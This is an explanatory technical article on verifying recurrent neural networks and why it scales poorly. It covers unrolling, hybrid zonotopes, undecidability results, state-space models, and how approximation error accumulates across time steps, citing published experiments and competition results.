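# Why recurrent neural networks are hard to verify at scale, and verification in parts

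## Recurrent networks and what it means to verify one

Verifying a neural network means proving that no input in a stated set makes the network produce a forbidden output. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Most verification research concerns feed-forward networks, which compute each output from the current input alone. A recurrent network also uses values stored from earlier inputs, so a proof about it has to cover whole sequences of inputs. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) lists machine translation, health applications and speaker recognition among the uses of recurrent networks, and in all of these the right output depends on earlier inputs.

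### Neurons, layers and memory units

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed factor, called a weight, sums the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. The usual activation function in verification research is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel on the same inputs, and a feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Verification starts after training has fixed the weights and biases.

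Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network with three hidden ReLU neurons computes the larger of two numbers exactly, using the identity max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + b. He then keeps the same structure but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13. The altered network outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, all close to the true maximum. Working through the weights for the inputs 4 and 1,000 gives about 997.25, an error more than ten times larger than any in those samples, and the error keeps growing with the second input.

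A recurrent network adds memory units. A memory unit stores one neuron's value at one time step and feeds it back in at the next. A hidden layer (one between input and output) whose neurons have memory units is a recurrent layer, and its update rule is

v(t) = f(W x(t) + H v(t−1) + b)

Here x(t) is the list of numbers arriving at step t, v(t) is the list of the layer's values, b holds the biases and f is the activation function. The matrix W holds the weights on the new input, and its entry in row i and column j is the weight of input j in the sum of neuron i. H holds the weights on the stored values, and its entry in row i and column j is the weight of neuron j's previous value in the new sum of neuron i. Every stored value can therefore affect every neuron in the layer, and a layer of 100 neurons has up to 10,000 weights in H alone. The stored values start at zero, and W, H and b stay the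 same at every step. In a network with several recurrent layers, x(t) for a higher layer is the output of the layer below it at the same step.

The running example of Jacoby and colleagues has a single memory unit, all weights equal to 1 and no bias:

v(t) = max(0, v(t−1) + x(t))

On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 it behaves as follows.

| Step t | Input x(t) | Stored value v(t−1) | Sum | New value v(t) |
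|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The network's final value depends on the order of its inputs. The same four numbers in the order −3, −1, 0.5, 1.5 give the values 0, 0, 0.5 and 2, so the network ends at 2 instead of 0.

Many practical recurrent networks use a more elaborate unit, the LSTM cell (long short-term memory). It has a stored value c(t) and three gates, each a number between 0 and 1 that the cell recomputes at every step from the current input and its own previous output. The forget gate F(t) sets how much of the old stored value survives. The input gate I(t) sets how much of a newly computed candidate value z(t) enters, and the output gate O(t) sets how much of the result leaves the cell as its output h(t):

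c(t) = F(t) · c(t−1) + I(t) · z(t)

h(t) = O(t) · tanh(c(t))

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. In the plain update rule, H multiplies the stored values by fixed weights. The LSTM cell instead multiplies F(t) by c(t−1), and both vary with the input sequence. This makes a proof harder. A verifier can treat a ReLU as two linear cases because it is a straight line on either side of zero, but a product of two varying quantities is not linear on any region. Jacoby and colleagues work with the plain rule and leave LSTM cells to future work.

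### Verification queries

A verification query for a recurrent network has four parts: the network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs, and a horizon T, the number of time steps over which the property must hold. By convention, the output condition describes what must *not* happen, so verification means checking whether any allowed input sequence leads to a forbidden output within T steps. If one does, it is a counterexample; otherwise, the property holds. A feed-forward query has the same form without the horizon. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate the feed-forward case with a tiny network and the claim that any input up to 5 gives an output below 20. The input −10 is a counterexample because it gives exactly 20, although other inputs satisfy the claim, such as 4, which gives 4.

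For the one-unit recurrent network, they ask whether the output can reach 16 at any of the first five steps if every input is between −3 and 3. The stored value is never negative, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Each step can therefore raise it by at most 3, so v(t) ≤ v(t−1) + 3. Starting from zero, the value is at most 3 after one step, 6 after two, and 15 after five. No allowed input sequence can make the output reach 16, so the property holds.

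A small change to the threshold or the horizon can make the property fail. Five inputs of 3 reach 15, so the same query with 15 in place of 16 has a counterexample. With a horizon of six steps, the value can reach 18, so a proof of the original property for T = 5 does not extend to T = 6.

Most published experiments test a property called local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave its label unchanged. Bollig explains that specifications of this kind are attractive because anyone can write them down, even though nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a dog". A network is locally robust at a particular input, for a radius ε, if the original label still scores strictly higher than every other label after each number in the input changes by at most ε.

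Every input at every step of a sequence can change by up to ε, and the effects can add up. Suppose the one-unit network labels a sequence "high" when its value after two steps exceeds 1.5. The sequence (0.5, 1.5) gives 2, a margin of 0.5. If each input can drop by ε, the final value can drop by 2ε, so the label is safe only for ε below 0.25. With one step and the same margin, the label would be safe for any ε below 0.5.

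### What a verifier can answer

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it settles every query given enough time. The developers of PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, say it is both sound and complete for ReLU networks in their entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). SobolBox, an unsound tool in the same competition, samples a network's outputs, refines the extremes, and declares the property proved if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developer describes such verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, because a violation can lie between the samples.

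Sound methods usually gain speed through over-approximation, which replaces the network's real behaviour with a larger, simpler set that contains all of it and possibly some behaviour the network cannot produce. If the larger set contains no violation, neither does the network. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that violation. In the one-unit example, suppose a method has established only that the stored value before the fifth step lies between 0 and 14. Adding an input of 3 to 14 gives 17, which is over 16, so the method cannot rule out a violation, although the real network never exceeds 15. With the tighter range of 0 to 12, the same step gives at most 15, and the method can complete the proof.

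In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report far fewer proofs for a tool that stops at an inconclusive answer than for one that keeps working. The competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample, then tries one round of over-approximation, and returns "unknown" if that fails. It proved 544 properties on the 3,373 queries of the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, starts from similar bounds but splits undecided queries into smaller cases and tightens the bounds on each, and it proved 1,982. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples, with SuperSimple finding 1,007 and α,β-CROWN finding 1,182.

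Even when an algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. The competition organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN.

### How hard the feed-forward problem is

Verifying a feed-forward ReLU network is NP-complete, even when the input and output conditions are simple linear inequalities. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and here you can check a counterexample by running the network on it. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. SAT ReLU, a benchmark Edoardo Manino built for the competition, does such a translation. It turns a logical formula over true-or-false variables into a network with one input per variable, each between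 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 when the formula is true. Another output is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1, and the query forbids that. Finding an input that satisfies the query is then the same as finding values that make the formula true, which is a standard hard problem in computer science.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each can be on the zero side or the positive side, and once every ReLU's side is fixed, the whole network is linear and the query is easy. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advice to aircraft to prevent collisions, have 300 neurons each, so each network allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Every known complete method takes exponential time on its worst cases, and most computer scientists expect that no method can avoid this, though nobody has proved it.

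A particular network may still be practical to verify even though the general problem is NP-complete. Over a small set of inputs, many ReLUs never change sides, and a verifier need not split those. On ACAS Xu, the original verification times ran from seconds to days, with some queries unfinished, while the 2026 competition allowed each query 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues also give timings for six image classifiers trained to make their robustness provable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 queries, or about 5%. Widening one of the networks raised its share of timeouts from 6.58% to 14.33%, but widening another, which was trained against larger perturbations, left its share at about 1.3%. Difficulty therefore depends on more than size. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network into one that gives the same output for every input but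 whose ReLUs change sides more often, and the same property becomes harder to prove.

For a recurrent network with a fixed horizon of T time steps, copying the network once per step turns the query into a feed-forward one. The problem stays in NP, but the network becomes up to T times as large. Without a fixed horizon, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network. Bollig's chapter on recurrent networks covers the undecidability of the emptiness problem, which is to decide whether a network accepts any input sequence.

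### What the verification competition covers

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on equal-cost hardware, using benchmarks that researchers and companies propose. Kaulen and colleagues report 25 benchmarks for 2025. Ladner and colleagues report 30 for 2026, with 553 networks and 3,618 queries.

| Benchmark | Task | Network type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
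| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | Fully connected | 275 |
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 |
| Collins RUL | Remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000–262,000 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | Convolutional with residual links | 3.6 million |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | Convolutional | 138 million |

Parameter counts make the field's progress look somewhat greater than it is. Some of the VGGNet16 queries change only a single pixel, so most of the input stays fixed. The vision transformer benchmark uses models cut to two or three layers because full ones are too hard to verify, and the object detection benchmark uses a much smaller core than the original model.

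None of the 25 benchmarks from 2025 uses a recurrent network. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues give the network type of 26 of the 30 benchmarks, none of them recurrent. The other four have no description yet: one on adaptive cruise control, two variants of ACAS Xu, and one named Smart Turn. Every proposed benchmark received at least one vote and counted towards the scores, so voting does not explain the absence. The developers of α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV all list recurrent networks among the types they support, so the tools' stated abilities do not explain it either.

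The networks in VNN-COMP that handle time-series data have no memory. The Collins RUL networks, for example, take a whole window of sensor readings as one input. NN4SysBench, a suite of networks for tasks inside computer systems, replaces a recurrent network with a fully connected one in its learned Bloom filter, which estimates whether an item belongs to a stored set. The original filter used a recurrent network with 16 hidden units, of a type related to the LSTM, while the suite's version has two inputs and no recurrence. VNN-COMP takes some benchmarks from the same project, but not this one. Measured results on recurrent networks therefore come from individual papers, and their running times are hard to compare because each paper uses its own networks, properties and hardware.

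## Unrolling a recurrent network over time

Unrolling copies a recurrent network across time steps, which turns a fixed-horizon query into one about a feed-forward network with exactly the same outputs. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues proposed this approach and proved it exact in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019). They knew of no earlier method for verifying recurrent networks.

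### Copying the network

Unrolling a network for T time steps means copying it T times and deleting the memory units. The weights in H, which used to multiply the stored values, now connect the hidden neurons of each copy to those of the next. The first copy needs no connections from an earlier copy because the stored values start at zero. All T inputs enter together as one long list.

For the one-unit network v(t) = max(0, v(t−1) + x(t)), three steps give three ordinary ReLU neurons:

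v₁ = max(0, x₁)

v₂ = max(0, v₁ + x₂)

v₃ = max(0, v₂ + x₃)

On the inputs 0.5, 1.5 and −1, they produce 0.5, 2 and 1, as the recurrent network does. Because the two networks agree on every sequence of length T, a proof or counterexample for one also holds for the other. Unrolling therefore never causes an inconclusive answer, although the feed-forward verifier may still run out of time.

In a strict feed-forward network, each layer receives values only from the layer directly before it, so an input for step 3 has to pass through two earlier layers to reach the neurons that use it. Akintunde and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Input on Start multiplies every input by its weights in the first layer and carries the products forward. Input on Demand carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one only in the layer that uses it.

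Both versions compute the same function, but they differ in size. Until a step's input is used, each layer must carry it forward, which takes one number per hidden unit under Input on Start and one number per raw input under Input on Demand. In a network with 16 hidden units, two inputs per step and eight steps, the later inputs are carried through 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 layers in total, so Input on Start carries 448 numbers and Input on Demand carries 56.

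### The pendulum experiments

Akintunde and colleagues tested both versions on a network of that size, which they had trained to keep a pendulum upright. At each step the network receives the pendulum's angle and angular velocity and pushes left or right with a fixed force. A separate feed-forward network approximates the pendulum's motion. The pendulum starts up to π/64 to the right of vertical and may already be moving further right. The property to verify is that, after a given number of steps, the pendulum is less than ε to the left of vertical.

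Their tool translates the query into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, a variable that is either 0 or 1 records whether the ReLU outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. The table shows the solver's times, in seconds on a laptop processor, for the loosest and strictest of the four values of ε.

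| Steps | On Start, ε = π/10 | On Demand, ε = π/10 | On Start, ε = π/70 | On Demand, ε = π/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.247 | 0.552 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 20.57 | 10.04 | 0.663 | 0.294 |
| 7 | 54.30 | 31.93 | 207.8 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 693.2 | 0.689 | 243.3 | 0.703 |

At eight steps, Input on Demand was about 340 to 1,000 times faster across the four values of ε, for the same network and question. Akintunde and colleagues' figures show that it was faster in every test from four steps on, but slower in five of the eight tests at two and three steps. They write, however, that it was faster in all cases.

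The times under Input on Demand sometimes fall as the number of steps grows. For ε = π/10, they climb to 32 seconds at seven steps and then fall below one second at eight. These drops probably occur because the property becomes false, since a solver can stop at the first counterexample but must exclude every possibility to prove the property. At three steps and ε = π/70, for example, the tool found that a pendulum starting upright and at rest ends 0.046 radians to the left, just past the limit of 0.045, because the network pushes left every time. The drops also come later for larger values of ε, as one would expect of a pendulum that keeps falling.

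Akintunde and colleagues conclude that their tool "scales well with the number of steps". Eight steps of one small network is weak evidence for that, and the slower runs were probably proofs, which were quickly getting harder. The problem also grew faster than the number of steps. From one step to eight, the number of variables rose from 273 to 4,970 under Input on Demand and to 11,130 under Input on Start. This is partly because the network acts at every step and each action changes its next input. The algorithm adds a new unrolling of length n at each step n, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the hidden layer instead of eight.

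### Counting the growth

For a query about a single input sequence, one copy of the network per time step is enough. Jacoby and colleagues count (T − 1) · n new nodes when a network with n memory units is unrolled over T steps, excluding nodes that only carry inputs forward. A network with 16 memory units therefore gains 112 nodes over eight steps. Jacoby and colleagues note that real applications can involve hundreds of steps, and their own method ran much faster than unrolling on their benchmarks.

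With L recurrent layers, the unrolled network forms a grid of L × T layer copies. Each copy receives values from the layer below at the same step and from its own layer at the previous step. Each move along a path from the first input to the last output goes up one layer or forward one step, so the longest path passes through L + T − 1 copies.

Unrolling eight ReLU units over 20 steps gives 160 ReLUs, each either on or off, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns (about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸), compared with 2⁸ = 256 for a single step. Doubling the number of steps, the units per layer or the number of layers has the same effect on this count, but produces networks with different shapes.

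| Network | ReLUs | Layer copies | Longest path | Connections from one step to the next, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 8 units, 20 steps | 160 | 20 | 20 | 1,216 |
| 1 layer of 8 units, 40 steps | 320 | 40 | 40 | 2,496 |
| 1 layer of 16 units, 20 steps | 320 | 20 | 20 | 4,864 |
| 2 layers of 8 units, 20 steps | 320 | 40 | 21 | 2,432 |

Doubling the horizon lengthens the path and adds inputs, each of which can vary. Doubling the layer width doesn't change the path's length, but it quadruples the number of weights in H, which connect one step to the next. A second layer adds a layer copy at every step but lengthens the path by only one. Each change on its own squares the maximum number of patterns, from 2¹⁶⁰ to 2³²⁰.

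### Why solvers check far fewer patterns

A solver rarely has to check anywhere near 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. As in any feed-forward network, it need not split ReLUs that never change sides. Fixing one ReLU's side can also settle others in later copies. And the solver can discard a group of patterns at once when a rough bound shows that none of them leads to a forbidden output.

In the one-unit network with inputs between −3 and 3, all five ReLUs in the five-step unrolling can be on or off, which gives 32 patterns. But with the bound of 3 per step, a solver can prove that the output stays below 16 without splitting any ReLUs. If every input were between 1 and 3, all five ReLUs would always be on, leaving only one pattern.

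These savings shrink the exponent, but it usually still grows with the horizon. If only one ReLU in ten is undecided, a network with eight units has 16 undecided ReLUs over 20 steps, which leaves 65,536 patterns. Over 40 steps it has 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion. The proportion of undecided ReLUs can also change from step to step as the range of possible stored values widens or narrows.

### Hybrid zonotopes

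Some exact methods track the set of values the network can reach instead of building the unrolled network. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks via Hybrid Zonotopes*, represent this set as a hybrid zonotope. Each point in a hybrid zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by a multiplier. Some multipliers can take any value between −1 and 1, others can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations limit which values can occur together. The two-valued multipliers allow one formula to describe a set made of many separate flat-sided pieces, which is the kind of set that ReLUs produce.

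The method pushes such a set through each layer at each time step and tracks which stored values can occur together with which new ones. A ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero adds nothing to the set's description. Each undecided ReLU, whose input could be positive or negative, adds four continuous multipliers, one two-valued multiplier and three equations. The method avoids copying the network, but the description still grows with the number of undecided ReLUs over all steps so far. To check safety, the method solves one mixed-integer program for each step after the first.

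Zhang and Xu tried it on two carts joined by springs and dampers. One recurrent layer with four memory units models the carts, and another with eight units controls them. Reaching step 5 from step 1 takes four passes through these 12 units, or 48 hidden ReLUs. The numbers of undecided ReLUs at steps 2 to 5 were 3, 5, 6 and 9, so the exact set at step 5 needed nine two-valued multipliers. Nine multipliers allow 512 patterns, compared with about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ if all 48 ReLUs were undecided.

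The example is favourable because the starting positions vary by only 0.5 and the starting speeds by 0.25, and no new input enters after the start, since each step's output is the next step's input. A speech recogniser would receive new input at every step. With 12 memory units and five steps, the test is also smaller than the 2019 pendulum test, and Zhang and Xu give no running times for it. As with the pendulum, a proof would cover the trained model of the carts and would apply to real carts only as far as the model is accurate.

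For larger cases, Zhang and Xu let the user cap the number of two-valued multipliers. If the input to a ReLU ranges from α to β, with α below zero and β above it, they give that ReLU the score −αβ/2. The ReLUs with the highest scores stay exact, and the method over-approximates the rest. For example, a ReLU with a range of −1 to 3 scores 1.5 and one with a range of −0.1 to 3 scores 0.15, so the method over-approximates the second one first. With a cap of two in the cart example, the computed sets contained the exact ones but were larger.

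The method also runs backwards from an unsafe region to compute which starting states lead there after a given number of steps. Zhang and Xu used this to find all the starting states in their example that reach a chosen unsafe region at step 5.

### When no horizon is fixed

Unrolling requires a fixed number of steps, T. Without one, a verifier could unroll the network for one step, then two, then three, and it would eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but the search would never end if there were none.

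No algorithm can solve this problem for every recurrent network. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks with rational weights (fractions of whole numbers) can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. About 1,000 units are enough to build a single network that can run any program. Their activation function returns 0 for negative numbers, leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, and returns 1 for anything larger. Two ReLUs can reproduce it, as max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1). A general verifier for such networks could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

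Bollig proves a version for networks closer to those in this field, with rational weights, ReLU hidden units and a single output that a sigmoid function maps to a value between 0 and 1. Their inputs are strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. No algorithm can decide for every such network whether some string makes the output at least ½. The same is true for an output of exactly ½ or more than ½.

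The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of strings, whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, makes the first strings joined together equal to the second strings joined together. Bollig builds a network that stores each joined string as a binary fraction. Reading a new bit u changes the stored fraction p to (u + p)/2, so starting from 0, the bits 1, 0 and 1 give 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. The network then computes (p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2 from the two fractions, which equals ½ only if they are equal.

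Each new bit makes the fraction one digit longer, so the proof depends on exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. Real computers round, so eight memory units with 32 bits each can hold at most 2²⁵⁶ combinations of values, or about 10⁷⁷. A shortest counterexample never repeats a combination, so unrolling the network for that many steps would settle the question in principle, though nobody could do it. The question also becomes decidable if the hidden units can output only 0 or 1, a point made in one of Bollig's exercises.

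### State-space models

The same limits apply to a newer family of networks with memory. State-space models are an alternative to transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. They update their stored values by

h(t) = A(t) · h(t−1) + u(t)

where A(t) and u(t) may depend on the current input. The update applies no activation function to the stored values, and a feed-forward network reads them afterwards. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, studied how hard it is to decide whether any input sequence makes such a model give a chosen output. The table shows their results for models where A(t) is diagonal, so that each stored value has its own multiplier.

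| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the sequence length | Undecidable |
| Length limit T, counted as T symbols | NP-complete |
| Length limit T, written in binary | PSPACE-hard, within NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists expect it to be larger. NEXPTIME is a still larger class, in which even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time.

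The undecidability proof uses the stored values as two counters that go up or down by one at each step. Two such counters can simulate any program. A counter that reaches n needs only about log₂ n bits, so the question stays undecidable even when precision grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

The two rows with a length limit differ only in how they measure the size of the question. A limit of one million steps takes 20 bits to write in binary, but unrolling the network that far takes a million copies of it. The question is NP-complete if those copies count towards its size, and harder if only the 20 bits do.

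Alsmann and Lange prove that, with a fixed number of bits and no limit on sequence length, if any sequence gives the chosen output, one of at most exponential length does. An algorithm can search for such a sequence step by step while keeping only the current stored values, so the problem is in PSPACE. The search can still take exponentially many steps.

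## Approximation error that builds up across time steps

Exact methods slow down because they may have to consider both sides of every undecided ReLU. Faster methods bound each activation function between two straight lines, so the verifier handles only linear formulas. These bounds over-approximate the network and add a small error at each neuron. In a recurrent network, that error enters the memory and can affect every later step.

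### Replacing a ReLU with two lines

Suppose a verifier has established that the sum z entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If the whole range is on one side of zero, a single line describes the ReLU exactly, so the approximation costs something only when l is below 0 and u is above it. The lowest line that stays above the ReLU on that range joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u):

upper line = u(z − l)/(u − l)

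The largest gap is at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line gives −lu/(u − l). *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) uses the example l = −0.04 and u = 0.09. The gap is then 0.04 × 0.09/0.13, or about 0.028, which is almost a third of the largest value this ReLU can output.

Lin and Hong's lower line is the parallel line through the origin, uz/(u − l). At z = −0.04 it gives −0.028, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The region between the two lines has area −lu, which is twice the score −αβ/2 that Zhang and Xu use to decide which ReLUs to keep exact. Doubling both l and u doubles the vertical gap between the lines, so wider ranges make the approximation looser.

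Tanh and sigmoid are curved, so bounding them between two straight lines always leaves some gap. The gap is usually largest when the input range covers both the steep middle of the curve and one of its flat ends.

### How an early error reaches later steps

Take a network with one memory unit and recurrent weight h:

v(t) = max(0, h · v(t−1) + x(t))

Let e(t) be the most by which a value that the lines allow at step t can differ from the real value for the same inputs. The next step multiplies the stored value by h, so it multiplies the error by |h|. The ReLU cannot enlarge the error further because its slope is at most 1, but replacing it with lines adds a new error of at most the gap g. Therefore

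e(t+1) ≤ |h| · e(t) + g

The table starts from no error and uses the gap of 0.028 from above.

| Step | Largest error, \|h\| = 0.5 | Largest error, \|h\| = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.727 |
| 20 | 0.056 | 5.227 |

With |h| = 0.5, the total error levels off at g/(1 − |h|) = 0.056, where old errors shrink as fast as new ones are added. With |h| = 1, the total rises by 0.028 per step and reaches 0.56 by step 20. With |h| = 1.2, the error from step 1 alone grows to about 0.89 by step 20.

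The recursion uses a fixed g, but in practice g tends to grow too, because an error widens the range that enters the next ReLU. Suppose the real sum lies between 0.01 and 0.30, so the ReLU is always on and needs no approximation. An error of 0.05 in each direction widens that range to −0.04 to 0.35, and the verifier then has to use two lines, with a gap of about 0.036.

In a layer with several units, each unit receives errors from all the others. If every unit's error is at most e, unit i receives at most e times the sum of the absolute weights in row i of H. Eight weights of 0.2 add up to 1.6, so a layer can amplify errors even when each of its weights is small. This bound is a worst case, since errors with opposite signs partly cancel.

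### Propagating bounds backwards through time

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) brought this kind of approximation to recurrent networks. The method works backward from the output to the first input. The output is a weighted sum of the last stored values, so the method replaces each activation with one of its lines to get a formula in terms of the last input and the previous stored values. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where a stored value has a positive coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is negative. It repeats this at each earlier step until only inputs remain.

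A network with two memory units, p and m, is enough to show the steps:

p(t) = max(0, x(t))

m(t) = max(0, m(t−1) − p(t−1) + x(t) + 1)

Let each input lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be m at step 2. At step 1, m₁ equals x₁ + 1 exactly, because that sum is never negative. The sum entering m₂ is therefore x₁ − p₁ + x₂ + 2. Here p₁ has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound needs its lower line, which is x₁/2 on the range −1 to 1. This gives

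m₂ ≤ x₁/2 + x₂ + 2 ≤ 3.5

The same substitution with the upper line shows that the sum entering m₂ is never negative, so the second step adds no error. The real maximum is 3, and the error of 0.5 comes entirely from step 1, where the lower line allows p₁ = 0.5 when x₁ = 1, although the real value is 1. A verifier with this bound cannot prove that the output stays below 3.2. Bounding m₁ and p₁ separately would give a looser bound of 4, because it leaves out their shared dependence on x₁.

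For a longer sequence, the final formula has one group of coefficients per time step, and its maximum over the allowed inputs has a closed form. The method also needs the range of every sum inside the network, which it calculates in a similar way. It then searches for the largest perturbation radius at which the correct label's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other label's highest possible score.

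Ko and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, feeding in each image as a sequence of 4, 7 or 14 frames. They compared the radius they could certify with the size of the perturbations an attack needed to change the label. The true radius lies between the two. The table gives averages for networks with 32 hidden units, where the radius limits how much each pixel value can change.

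| Network | Steps | Certified radius | Attack radius | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Plain | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| Plain | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

As the number of time steps increased from 4 to 14, the certified radius roughly halved while the attack radius rose slightly. The longer networks were therefore probably no easier to fool, and most of the drop in certified radius came from looser bounds.

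Adding hidden units, by contrast, increased the certified radius. In plain networks with four steps, it rose from 0.0190 with 32 units to 0.0243 with 128. But the attack radius rose faster, from 0.2561 to 0.3537, so the bounds became slightly looser relative to it. The pattern was stronger in the LSTMs, where the certified radius rose by 8% and the attack radius by 30%.

Ko and colleagues also certified one frame at a time on digits recorded as pen strokes, and found that the certified radius was larger for later points than for earlier ones. They attribute this to the geometry of writing, since moving one point shifts all the points after it. Error accumulation could produce a similar pattern, because a change at an early step passes through more approximated activations before it reaches the output. A small certified radius could therefore mean either that the network is sensitive to changes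 in that frame or that the bound is loose.

### Bounding products inside LSTM cells

An LSTM cell multiplies its gates by other varying quantities, so the verifier has to bound σ(x) · y and σ(x) · tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid. Each product is a curved surface over a rectangle of possible (x, y) values, and the verifier has to bound it with one plane above and one below. For a ReLU, a simple formula gives the best upper line, but no such formula exists for these planes.

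Ko and colleagues found each plane by gradient descent, which was slow. Certifying 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for those with 14, on a server with 16 graphics processors. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced this search with a faster one in their tool, Prover. To find a lower plane Ax + By + C, Prover works in two stages:

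1. It samples 100 points in the rectangle and solves a small linear program for A, B and C. The plane must lie on or below the surface at every sampled point, with the smallest possible total distance to it.
2. The surface may still dip below the plane between samples. Prover calculates the largest such dip exactly, by checking the corners and the points where the slope of the difference is zero, and lowers the plane by that amount.

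The second stage makes the bound sound. Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method on a single LSTM cell with one input between −1.2 and 1.2, where the property is that output h₂ always exceeds output h₁. The cell computes h₂ = σ(o) · tanh(c), and the lower plane is 0.04o + 0.46c + 0.01. From the cell's equations, o lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and c between about 0.23 and 0.77. At the top of both ranges the product is about 0.54 and the plane gives 0.43. (The paper prints a range of −0.79 to 0.62 for c, apparently by mistake, since the plane is not a lower bound there.)

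With one pair of planes per product, Prover can show only that h₂ − h₁ is at least −0.11, which is inconclusive, although the real difference never falls below about 0.10. Prover then computes four more planes for each bound by sampling from triangular parts of the rectangle, and takes a weighted average of all five. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so Prover can adjust the weights freely to improve the final result. In the example, this raises the bound on h₂ − h₁ to 0.01, which proves the property. The plane closest to one product is therefore not always the best for the whole network.

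Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, changed the criterion for choosing the two planes. The planes and the vertical sides through the rectangle's four edges enclose a box with a slanted top and bottom, called a truncated rectangular prism. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the height of the box at its centre. Their tool, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of this height and the tilt of the two planes, with a weight of 0.674 on height. It uses the tilt as a proxy for the surface area of the box.

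Lin and colleagues criticise Prover for choosing the upper and lower planes independently. In DeepPrism's final formula, however, every term and constraint involves only one of the planes, so solving for each plane separately would give the same result. DeepPrism's improvement over Prover probably comes from the penalty on tilt and from measuring height at the centre instead of at random samples.

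They report the percentage of MNIST images that each tool certified at a perturbation radius of 0.012, using one pair of planes per product:

| Steps | Units per layer | LSTM layers | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14 | 53 |

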